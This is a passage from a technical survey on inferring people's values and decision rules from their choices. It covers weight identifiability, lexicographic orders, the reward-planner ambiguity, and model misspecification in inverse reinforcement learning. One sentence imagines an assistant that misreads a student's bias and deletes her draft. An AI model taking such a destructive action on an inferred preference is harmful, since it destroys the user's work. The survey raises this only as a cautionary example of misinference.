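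Mistakes do not help much in identifying her weights here. If one road beats another by 0.1 on efficiency and 0.2 on sustainability, it is worth 0.1w_E + 0.2w_S more to her, and every other difference is a multiple of this one. How often she chooses each road can therefore determine only the sum w_E + 2w_S. If that sum is 4, her weights may be 2 and 1, or 1 and 1.5, or she may care about only one of the two values. The same problem arose with the commuter who booked shared rides, because only the sum of her weights on speed and comfort affected her choices.

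Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, state the general condition for people who compare options with Boltzmann-style noise. The differences between the options have to span all the values. With two values, this means that at least one pair must offer a different exchange between them from the others. With d values, the observer needs d pairs whose differences are independent, in the sense that no pair's differences are a weighted sum of the others'. Given this condition, Cherukuri and Lala prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

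d log(1/δ)/ε²,

where ε is the error allowed in the weights and δ is the chance of missing that target. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The formula leaves out a constant, which can be very large when the values almost always move together. In the simulated road network that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use, correlation between the values makes the drivers' weights harder to learn.

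One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. When a person picks a dominant option, the choice fits every set of positive weights and every strict order of the attributes, so it doesn't show how the person ranks them. Choices outside the laboratory may often be uninformative for this reason. *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* (Simsek, 2013) examined 51 natural environments and found that dominance is prevalent in them.

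### Weights steep enough to pass for strict priority

So far we have assumed that the driver adds up weighted scores. If she might follow a strict order instead, the observer has to work out which form of ranking she uses as well as which order her values are in. With a limited set of options, both forms can lead to the same choice every time.

A traveller might compare hotels first on whether they are quiet, then on whether they are near the station, and then on whether they serve breakfast, using each later feature only to break ties. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce this ranking because each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it. A quiet hotel with neither of the other features scores 4, while a noisy one with both scores 3. The totals for all eight combinations run from 0 to 7, in the same order as the traveller's ranking. With ten such features, the top weight would have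 to be 512.

Less steep weights can give a different result. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the noisy hotel scores 5 and beats the quiet one. So if the traveller picks the noisy hotel, she does not rank quietness strictly first. If she picks the quiet one, she may follow the strict rule or have steep weights, and we cannot tell which from any choice among these eight hotels.

The order of a person's values is easier to find than whether they apply it strictly or through weights. The traveller puts quietness first in either case, and choosing a hotel that is only quiet over one that is only near the station shows that quietness ranks higher. Units are also less of a problem, because each weight is the worth of turning one particular "no" into a "yes". In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) showed exactly when a weighted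 sum can represent a strict rule, and two variants of it, over attributes with a limited number of levels. They also developed a way to infer which kind of rule a person follows from choices between pairs. Simsek found that weights steep enough for a weighted sum to imitate a strict rule are also prevalent, so many real choices will not distinguish the two.

The same imitation is possible for choices over time if the Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions. Suppose the driver puts efficiency strictly first and sustainability second. With ten junctions and three turns at each, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies always make the same turn at the same junction. For a given starting point, some of these have the best possible efficiency. Let g be the smallest efficiency shortfall among the rest, and let M be the largest difference in sustainability between any two policies. If sustainability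 has a weight of 1 and efficiency has a weight W greater than M/g, a policy that falls short on efficiency loses at least Wg from its total and regains at most M through sustainability. Since Wg is greater than M, the policies with the highest total are the most sustainable of the most efficient ones.

The argument also holds for policies that sometimes choose turns at random, because their expected scores are averages of the scores of policies that never do. Repeating the calculation for every starting point and keeping the largest W gives a single weighted reward with the same optimal policies as the strict order. For the three routes, g is 0.3 and M is 0.9, so any W above 3 is enough.

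This seems to conflict with the claim by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, that there is generally no straightforward way to write a strict priority as a single reward. It is difficult because the W required depends on the environment. Suppose a new road opens that scores −1.81 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability, which is 0.01 worse than route 1 on efficiency but 0.8 better on sustainability. A driver who puts efficiency strictly first won't take it. A driver with weights of 4 and 1 loses 0.04 by switching but gains 0.8, so she switches. W would now have to exceed 80 to reproduce the strict driver's choice.

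Before the new road opened, both drivers took route 1 every evening and made the same choice from every pair of routes. An observer would have correctly concluded that both drivers ranked efficiency first in the original units, but could not have predicted which of them would take the new road.

### Where no single reward is enough

The argument for steep weights needs a smallest gap g, which does not exist if efficiency can vary continuously, because between any two travel times there is another. In that case, no function that assigns each option a single number can represent a strict order over two values, whether or not the function is a weighted sum. The standard reference is Debreu (1954), *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*.

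The proof starts by supposing that some function u gives each option a number that matches the strict order. For every efficiency level x, the clean option (x, 1) ranks above the dirty option (x, 0), so there is an interval between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). Any option with a higher efficiency ranks above both, so the intervals for different levels of x never overlap. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains. This would require at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer fractions than real numbers, so no such function exists.

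This problem can also arise for a driver with only three roads. An observer may want to rank all her policies, including those that take a given road with some probability, and probabilities vary continuously. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single reward function can rank every policy in the same way as a rule that combines several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can too. No single reward can reproduce the ranking given by a strict order if two of the order's rewards are neither trivial, nor equivalent, nor exact opposites of each other. The same is true, with a few exceptions, of a rule that maximises one value once another has reached a minimum level.

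A small change to one policy shows why a single reward can't represent strict priority. Suppose two policies tie on efficiency, and the second is greener. A reward that matches the strict order must give the greener policy a higher expected total. Now suppose the greener policy changes slightly, so that it takes a slower turn once in a great many trips. Its expected total changes smoothly with the probability of that turn, so if the probability is small enough, the greener policy still has the higher total. But it is now less efficient than the other policy, so the strict order ranks it second.

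This is consistent with the result about steep weights, because matching the best policies is much easier than matching the whole ranking. Some reward function always fits a single policy, as in the earlier example of a reward that copies the policy. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because a learning system in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so its reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. Someone observing a person's choices can therefore never show that a single reward is inadequate from optimal behaviour in one fixed environment. Most methods for learning rewards look for a single function, so they already assume that the person's values can be added together.

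### Risk as a test of strict priority

Choices under risk offer another way to look for a strict order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954. In the classical theory of expected utility, four axioms imply that a person acts as if she maximised the average of a single number. One of them is continuity, which means that if she prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good to her as q. Hausner showed that without continuity, the other three axioms still imply that she acts as if she gave each option a list of numbers and compared those numbers in strict order of priority.

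Shakerinava and colleagues describe a "safety first" preference, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. A driver with this preference violates continuity, because she will choose a slow, safe drive home over a faster one that carries any chance of a crash, even one in a billion.

This description of her would be false if she accepted even one risk of a crash, but no number of refusals can prove it. Suppose the fast drive is worth 1 more to her than the slow one, and a crash is worse than the slow drive by L. If she compares options by their expected total value and refuses a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, L must be at least 999,999. Refusing a one-in-a-billion risk raises that bound, but it stays finite, so an observer with finite data can show only that L is very large, not that her priority is absolute. Shakerinava and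 colleagues note that cases where people cannot trade one objective against another may be uncommon in practice.

Hausner's theorem also shows that, when a person's values have a strict order, the observer can add any multiple of a higher value to a lower one without changing any preference. Suppose the driver ranks efficiency first and sustainability second, and the observer replaces sustainability with sustainability plus five times efficiency. She consults this mixture only when two options tie on efficiency, and then the added term is the same for both. Her choices therefore cannot show whether her second value is sustainability or a mixture of the two. Known groundings can settle which it is only if the observer has good reason to leave the mixture off the list.

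Lower ranks are also hard to observe because the higher values seldom all tie, as Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. If one pair of options in ten ties on any given value, independently of the other values, then the top value decides 90 per cent of choices, the second 9 per cent and the third 0.9 per cent. An observer with a hundred choices could probably identify the top value but would have about one choice from which to learn about the third.

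### Choices that form a cycle

Thresholds make ties more common, and they can also make a person's choices misleading about the order of her values. Suppose the driver puts efficiency first with a threshold of 0.5. If all the roads near her home differ by less than 0.5 on efficiency, she decides every trip by sustainability and looks exactly like someone who puts sustainability first. If they all differ by more than 0.5, she looks like someone with a strict order and no threshold. The observer needs to see choices with both small and large gaps to infer both the order and the threshold.

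Such a mixture can produce a cycle, as it did with the three routes at the start. In a more symmetrical example from Hüyük and colleagues, the person gives the first value priority, and both values have a threshold of 1.

| Option | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | −2 |

She prefers A to B because the gap of 0.6 on the first value counts as a tie and A scores 2 higher on the second. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because C scores 1.2 higher on the first value, which exceeds the threshold. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind, known as lexicographic semiorders, in 1969.

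As with the routes, no single reward can reproduce this cycle, and Hüyük and colleagues show that adding a threshold to it does not help. If R(A) exceeds R(B) and R(B) exceeds R(C), each by more than the threshold, then R(A) exceeds R(C) by more than twice the threshold, so A must beat C. A strict order without thresholds cannot produce the cycle either.

If the person uses some order with thresholds, the cycle also shows that the first value has priority. A beats B by 2 on the second value and loses to B on the first, so if the second value had priority, she could prefer A to B only if a difference of 2 were large enough to count. But A beats C by 4 on the second value, so she would then also have to prefer A to C, and she does not. The first value's threshold must be above 0.6, since she ignores a difference of that size, and no higher than 1.2, since she acts on that one. Unlike the order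 of two weights, this priority does not depend on units, because doubling all the scores on one value only doubles its threshold.

A person can show the same cycle without giving either value strict priority. This happens, for example, if a loss of d on the first value counts as 5d³, so that small losses matter little and large ones matter disproportionately. A gap of 0.6 then counts as 1.08, less than the 2 she gains on the second value by choosing A over B, so she chooses A. A gap of 1.2 counts as 8.64, more than the 4 she would gain by choosing A over C, so she chooses C. An observer can distinguish her from someone with a strict order and a threshold by continuing to improve A on the second value. Once A's advantage over C on that value exceeds 8.64, she switches to A, while the person with the strict order stays with C however large the advantage becomes.

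Seeing a cycle once proves little, because chance can also produce one. If a person is indifferent between three options and tosses a coin for each pair, two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles. The observer has to offer each pair repeatedly and see which option the person picks more often. A Boltzmann-rational person with a single reward picks the better option more than half the time, so her majority choices cannot form a cycle.

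To allow for noise, Hüyük and colleagues give a probability to each of three verdicts on each value: clearly better, clearly worse or too close to call. On value i, the chance that the person finds option x clearly better than option y is

1/(1 + exp(−α_i(r_i(x) − r_i(y) − ε_i))),

where r_i is the reward for that value, ε_i is its threshold and α_i says how consistent she is. Only if the verdict is too close to call does she move on to the next value. Their method fits the rewards, the thresholds and the order together, and they have applied it to decisions about organ allocation as well as to simulated cancer treatment.

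A cycle is easier to see in such data when the person chooses more consistently. With α = 10 for both values, the formula gives A a 98 per cent chance of beating B, B a 98 per cent chance of beating C, and C an 88 per cent chance of beating A. With α = 1, A beats B only 48 per cent of the time, just short of the majority that Hüyük and colleagues report for this case. B beats A 42 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 10 per cent neither value decides the choice. An observer would need to see the same choice repeated several hundred times to be reasonably sure that A wins more often than B.

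## Inference when the person's decision rule is unknown

Every inference so far has assumed that the observer knows the person's decision rule, which links her values to her choices. A real observer does not know this rule and has to infer it from the same choices used to infer her values.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by her reward function R and her planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. To keep the problem separate from any shortage of data, they assume the observer already knows π perfectly.

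Suppose a driver always takes the safer of two roads, however much faster the other one is. The table shows three compatible pairs.

| Account of the driver | Reward for safe road | Reward for fast road | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, safety first | 2 | 1 | Takes the road with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, speed first | 1 | 2 | Takes the road with the lower reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Takes the safe road whatever the rewards |

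The anti-rational driver wants speed above all and always chooses against it. Such a person would be strange, but her driving is consistent with this account, and a car that relied on it would take the fast road for her. In the last row the planner ignores the rewards, so the two zeros could be any numbers. For any person and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into exactly what the person does. Without assumptions about the planner, a person's choices therefore rule out no reward function and no order of values.

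An assistant that doesn't know a person's reward function cannot guarantee low regret by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. If the assistant must choose between two roads, each with a reward anywhere from −1 to 1, choosing the wrong one gives a regret of up to 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

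Watching the driver in other towns would not help either, because in every town an anti-rational driver who puts speed first behaves like a rational one who puts safety first. New environments can reduce the ambiguity that Amin and Singh described, but only because Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally in every environment.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to choose the simplest. An observer could try this with planners and rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

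Take any compatible pair, including the true one. A program that outputs p and R needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of that instruction. Now start from a program for the policy. Another short instruction, of length c′, builds the pair with no preferences, by setting every reward to zero and telling the planner to output π regardless. Putting the two steps together gives

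K(no preferences) ≤ K(p, R) + c + c′.

If the shortest program for the driver's true planner and reward has a million characters, the program for the pair with no preferences might need a hundred more. An equally short addition can produce a pair whose reward copies her policy, giving her 1 for whatever she does, and whose planner always takes the highest immediate reward. Under that pair she never makes a mistake, so if she misses her exit while talking, she wanted to miss it.

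The anti-rational pair is even closer in length. It puts a minus sign in front of every reward, and its planner puts another in front of whatever reward it receives. The signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same while every preference is reversed. (For the driver, negating the rewards turns 2 and 1 into −2 and −1, and adding 3 to both gives the 1 and 2 in the table.) The two programs differ by about the length of two minus signs, and which is shorter can depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest or the smallest number in a list.

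Other measures of simplicity do not work much better. An observer who looks only for the simplest reward will choose the zero reward, and one who looks only for the simplest planner will choose the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the planner-reward pair with no preferences is still among the simplest when a program's running time counts toward its complexity.

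However, these steps show only that the odd pairs are nearly as simple as the true one, not that they are simpler. If the true pair happens to be the shortest way to generate the driver's behaviour, an observer who insists on the shortest program will find it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any sensible pair is much longer than the shortest, mainly because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to treat this effect as an error and specify its size, while the pair with no preferences treats nothing as an error. This is suggestive at best, because any program that reproduces people's behaviour already has to generate the effect.

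Their conjecture can be compared with physics, where one could "explain" the universe by a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. But physicists can test a theory by its predictions, while all the compatible pairs make the same predictions, and the observer needs to separate the person's values from the decision rule. The result about minus signs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is more damaging for anyone who wants to know the order of a person's values, because it means simplicity gives no good reason to prefer the true order to its exact reverse.

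### What each way out has to assume

People routinely distinguish what someone was trying to do from the mistakes they made, and they often agree on which is which. If a driver passes her exit and swears, everyone in the car concludes that she meant to take it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

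An observer can borrow these assumptions but then has to trust them. They are good enough to dismiss the anti-rational driver but less reliable on finer questions. In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

Evidence about the person's internal reasoning might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Both versions of Alice are rational, but in this hand they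 have opposite reward functions and different beliefs about who will win.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether the line that estimates her chances of winning uses the cards or Bob's manner, but only if the observer knew what the variables stood for. Similarly, to infer a human Alice's values from her brain, the observer would need to know which brain states represent the cards and which represent a wish to win.

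A more common approach is to assume that the person has a particular bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example in which the observer assumes the wrong one. A student underestimates how long a paper will take. She starts a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes instead that she overvalues immediate rewards may infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

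### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by having a neural network learn the planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which is a strong assumption but does not exclude an anti-rational planner. So they added a second assumption, either that the observer knows the true rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To build in near-optimality, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before fitting it to the person's behaviour.

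Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some people were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, and each type also had a noisy version. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. To score an inferred reward function, they planned with it and measured the true reward the plan earned as a percentage of the maximum.

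Averaged over all the simulated people, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. Learning the planner earned 89.5 per cent when it used tasks with known rewards and 86.4 per cent when it assumed near-optimality. Training the same kind of network to treat everyone as Boltzmann-rational earned 79.7 per cent, and treating everyone as optimal earned 67.0 per cent.

For the optimal person, how well a method predicted her actions also had little to do with how well it recovered her reward. The middle column below gives the share of her actions that each method predicted correctly in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

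| Method | Actions predicted (%) | True reward earned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, rational by assumption | 25.7 | 98.1 |
| Learned planner, first trained to be optimal | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Learned planner without that training | 72.4 | 2.6 |

The method that predicted her best recovered almost nothing of what she wanted. Without the initial training, nothing steered the network towards a planner that seeks reward, and it found some other split that fitted her behaviour. This is what Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect. (Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which keeps all the prediction scores low.)

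Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a bias helps less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts. This is true for people whose choices contain no noise, including biased people. But for a Boltzmann-rational person, the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent, so its advantage depends heavily on who is being observed. Most researchers still assume rationality. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe both the economic and machine-learning branches of the field as inferring preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward.

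### A bias that looks like a different ranking

An observer can get the order of a person's values wrong even when the person is not anti-rational. Suppose a man eats dessert most evenings, and each dessert gives him one unit of pleasure now but takes away one unit of health later. Let w_P and w_H be the weights on pleasure and health, and assume no discounting over such a short time. A man without biases is then better off eating the dessert if w_P > w_H. An observer who sees him eat it will conclude that he ranks pleasure above health.

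A person deciding each evening whether to eat dessert may be biased towards the present, so that he gives later consequences only half their weight when he chooses. If dessert brings pleasure now and harms his health later, he leans towards eating it whenever w_P > 0.5w_H, where w_P and w_H are his weights on pleasure and health. With w_P = 2 and w_H = 3, the pleasure counts for 2 and the harm for 1.5. If he is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he eats dessert on 62 per cent of evenings. An observer who knows β but not the bias will calculate that w_P exceeds w_H by 0.5, when it is actually lower by 1, and watching him for another year will only make the observer more confident in the wrong ranking.

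The two accounts predict different choices if he has to order Thursday's dessert on Monday. Both the pleasure and the drawback are then in the future, so the bias halves both and he leans towards declining, whereas a man who really ranks pleasure first leans towards ordering. Shah and colleagues describe the same reversal with money. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. No one who discounts by a fixed factor per day would switch.

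The observer can infer from the reversal that the man's choices do not follow a single ranking with ordinary discounting, but not which choice is the mistake. Most people would say that he shows his real values on Monday and gives in to temptation on Thursday. It could also be that he finds it easy to be virtuous on Monday because the dessert is not in front of him. The observer needs a normative assumption to choose between these descriptions, even after learning exactly how the man behaves.

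### Which errors leave the inference intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong a behavioural model can be before it leads to a wrong reward. Let f be the observer's model, g the rule the person follows, and R* the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the observer infers some reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if R_h always agrees with R* in a chosen respect. Skalse and Abate consider two kinds of agreement, having the same optimal policies and the stricter condition of ranking all policies the same way.

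If the observer needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a wide range of errors. When the person has some chance of taking every action, the model gives the right answer exactly when the person takes the best actions most often. The earlier driver who picks a wrong road at random one evening in ten meets this condition, so the observer will still find her best road. The dessert eater does not, because by his own values he does the worse thing on most evenings.

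If the observer needs the ranking of all policies, the same model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive factor. The maximum causal entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong value of α.

Neither guarantee is about values, and the weaker one is compatible with getting their order wrong. Return to the driver with weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability. Suppose that her errors depend on how confusing the junctions are, so that she takes route 2 over route 1 on 80 per cent of evenings and over route 3 on 55 per cent. She still takes the better road most often from both pairs. Using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the observer will solve

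0.8w_S − 0.3w_E = 1.39
0.3w_E − 0.1w_S = 0.20

and get weights of about 1.4 on efficiency and 2.3 on sustainability. These weights pick the right road from both pairs but reverse the order of her values. When the highway closes, they also pick the wrong road, because they favour route 3 over route 1.

The model that assumes people act optimally is not robust to any error. Suppose the observer sees every action that the person treats as optimal. Under this model, each pattern of optimal actions belongs to exactly one group of reward functions, those that share it. If the person departs from her own pattern in even one state, she displays a pattern that belongs to a different group, and the observer infers the wrong group. A Boltzmann-rational policy contains more detail than a pattern of optimal actions, because its action frequencies can change without changing which action is most frequent.

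### Small errors with large effects

All the standard models are also sensitive to errors about the discount factor. Take the school-leaver again, who values the job at 8 and the degree, which she gets one step after enrolling, at 10. Suppose her discount factor is 0.89 but the observer assumes 0.9. Potential shaping with a potential of −100 for being enrolled gives a reward of −90 for enrolling, 110 for finishing and 100 for dropping out. At 0.9 this reward function fits as well as the true one, since −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9. But at her real discount factor, it values the course at −90 + 0.89 × 110 = 7.9, which is less than the job. An assistant who plans with it at 0.89 will advise her to take the job, although the course is worth 8.9 by her true rewards.

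Some potential is large enough to cause this, however small the error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem affects any model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, unless the person's actions don't affect where she ends up. They prove a similar result for S′-redistribution and errors about the transition function. For instance, a driver may take the drawbridge road because she wrongly believes that the bridge is seldom up. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds may conclude that she doesn't mind waiting.

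In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct rankings of policies. They later found that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition function can lead to very large errors in the reward. Known groundings remove some of these cases by ruling out an arbitrary reward of −90 for enrolling. But even with known groundings, the observer can still misjudge the dessert eater's values.

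Measuring the error in an inferred reward function requires a distance between reward functions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used the ordinary distance between lists of numbers in their study of wrong models. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that two reward functions can be very far apart by this measure and still rank all policies alike, as when one is a large multiple of the other, or very close and rank them in opposite orders, if all their numbers are tiny. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which seldom exists. Using their own distance, which runs from 0 to 1, they find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

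For example, if a driver with β = 1 values the left of two roads 0.02 more than the right, she takes it 50.5 per cent of the time. If some quirk lowers this to 49.5 per cent, the observer will infer the opposite preference, at a distance of 1 from the true one. The driver would lose very little from a mistake of this size, since the roads are almost equally good to her, but an observer who wanted to know which road she ranks first would have the wrong answer.

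Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a colleague of the driver gives efficiency a weight of 1.2 and sustainability a weight of 1. Roadworks close route 2, and he takes route 3 over route 1. An observer who thinks route 2 was open will infer that he prefers route 3 to route 2, which would be true only if he gave sustainability more than three times the weight of efficiency. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in 2020 and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that they can be catastrophic.

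### A known bias can be informative

The theorems describe what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of wrong models in simulations, where they knew the true rewards. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality by altering the equation an optimal planner solves. For example, shrinking the discount factor made a person short-sighted, and inflating the chances of good outcomes made her optimistic. They then generated behaviour in 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and calculated the probability an observer would assign to the true reward function.

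Observers who treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational did much worse than those who knew the bias. In some cases they would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial guess. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, which is set on a small grid and resembles the dessert eater example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see the larger one further away. The observer infers that the distant reward is not much larger.

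When the observer knew the bias and had enough data, seven of the eight departures from rationality could, at the right strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. Chan and colleagues had expected the opposite. In a simulated merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible reward functions. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merge normally otherwise.

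| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. The last column converts the log loss back into a probability. With four candidates, an observer who had seen no choices would give the true one 25 per cent.

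The observer does not always need to know the bias exactly. In many of the simulations, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. So did confusing a steep discount factor with a fixed limit on how far ahead the person plans. This suggests that an observer who allows for some present bias in the dessert eater may do better than one who allows for none. But the assumed strength still matters for inferring the order of his values. If the observer thinks he weights later costs by 0.9 when he chooses, but he really weights them by 0.5, his choosing dessert on 62 per cent of evenings will still look like a preference for pleasure over health.

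## Extra observations that narrow the possible rewards

To find out whether the school-leaver studies for the degree or for the sake of being a student, an observer needs to see what they choose when their circumstances change but the rewards stay the same, or needs a different kind of evidence.

### The same rewards with less patience

Suppose the job now pays her 7 at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the course is worth 9 to her whether she wants the degree or wants to be enrolled, so she studies. With a discount factor of 0.5, a degree one step away is worth only 5, so she takes the job if she wants the degree, but still studies if she wants to be enrolled, because she gets that 9 immediately.

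| What she wants | Enrolling | Finishing | Course at γ = 0.9 | Course at γ = 0.5 | Chance she studies at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The degree | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 12% |
| Some of each | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 50% |
| Enrolment | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 88% |

The last column assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. At γ = 0.9, she would study 88 per cent of the time in every row. An observer can work back from these frequencies to the worth of the course at each discount factor. If E is the reward for enrolling and F the reward for finishing, someone who wants the degree gives the observer two equations:

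E + 0.9F = 9
E + 0.5F = 5

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.4F = 4, so F = 10 and E = 0.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for people who maximise causal entropy. One policy leaves one number, V(s), undetermined for each state. A second policy, from the same reward under another discount factor or transition function, has its own set of undetermined numbers, but both sets must produce the same reward for every state and action. Ten junctions with three turns each give 30 equations for 20 unknowns. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choice. If the equations determine everything else, the reward is identifiable up to that constant.

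The extra equations also let the observer test the model's assumptions. Some reward always fits a single policy, but often no reward fits two policies together. When none does, either the two sets of choices do not come from the same reward or another assumption is wrong.

Cao and colleagues tried this on a random decision process with 10 states and five actions. Using only the policy for γ = 0.95, their method reproduced that policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the method recovered the reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

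F can be estimated more accurately because those two discount factors are far apart. In the school-leaver's equations, an error of 0.1 in the estimated difference between the two totals changes F by 0.25. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the left side after subtraction would be 0.01F, and the same error would change F by 10, enough to make a school-leaver who wants the degree appear to want to be enrolled.

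Nobody can lower their discount factor on request, so the observer would need two people who differ in patience but have identical rewards. A less patient classmate who takes the job may do so because they care less about degrees. The observer also has to know both discount factors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats the discount factor as known because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

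A change in the school-leaver's circumstances is easier to find than a change in her patience. Suppose there is a rumour that the college has a 4 in 9 chance of closing after she enrols, in which case she gets nothing more. With her usual discount factor of 0.9, the course is then worth 0.9 × 5/9 × 10 = 5 if she wants the degree and still 9 if she wants to be enrolled. The observer can therefore separate the two motives as well as after a loss of patience, provided that she has heard the rumour and believes the same odds as the observer.

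### When a second environment is enough

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the tables I − γ₁P_a¹ and I − γ₂P_a² side by side, where P_a¹ and P_a² hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions into one large table. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this table has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent equations (19 for ten junctions).

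In 100 randomly generated examples with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where the environments differed only in how often a random move replaced the chosen one, which was 20 per cent of the time in one and 40 per cent in the other.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. We subtract every other action's transition table from that of one chosen action and stack the differences, and the resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1. The school-leaver's problem fails this test. It has five states (the start, working, enrolled, graduated and dropped out), so the rank would have to be 4. She has a real choice in only two of them, and each contributes one independent row, so the rank is 2. The calculation above worked because we took the job's 7 as known and assumed that nothing after the job, the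 degree or dropping out mattered. Without these assumptions, adding 100 to the rewards for both the job and enrolling would leave her choices the same at every discount factor, because she never returns to the start.

Another obstacle is any part of the state that depends only on its own past, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state has such a part, observing people in different environments cannot identify the reward, however many people are observed. For example, a driver may gain or lose 5 in reward on every rainy evening, but she drives the same way in either case because she cannot affect the rain. We can still compare how much she values safety and speed, but we cannot learn from her driving how much she values good weather.

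The theorem gives the total reward for each step, which may not determine how she ranks her values. For example, if a road's pollution is always exactly proportional to its slowness, the weights on efficiency and sustainability cannot be determined separately. A second environment helps with the weights only if it breaks this proportionality, for instance by opening a road that is slow but clean.

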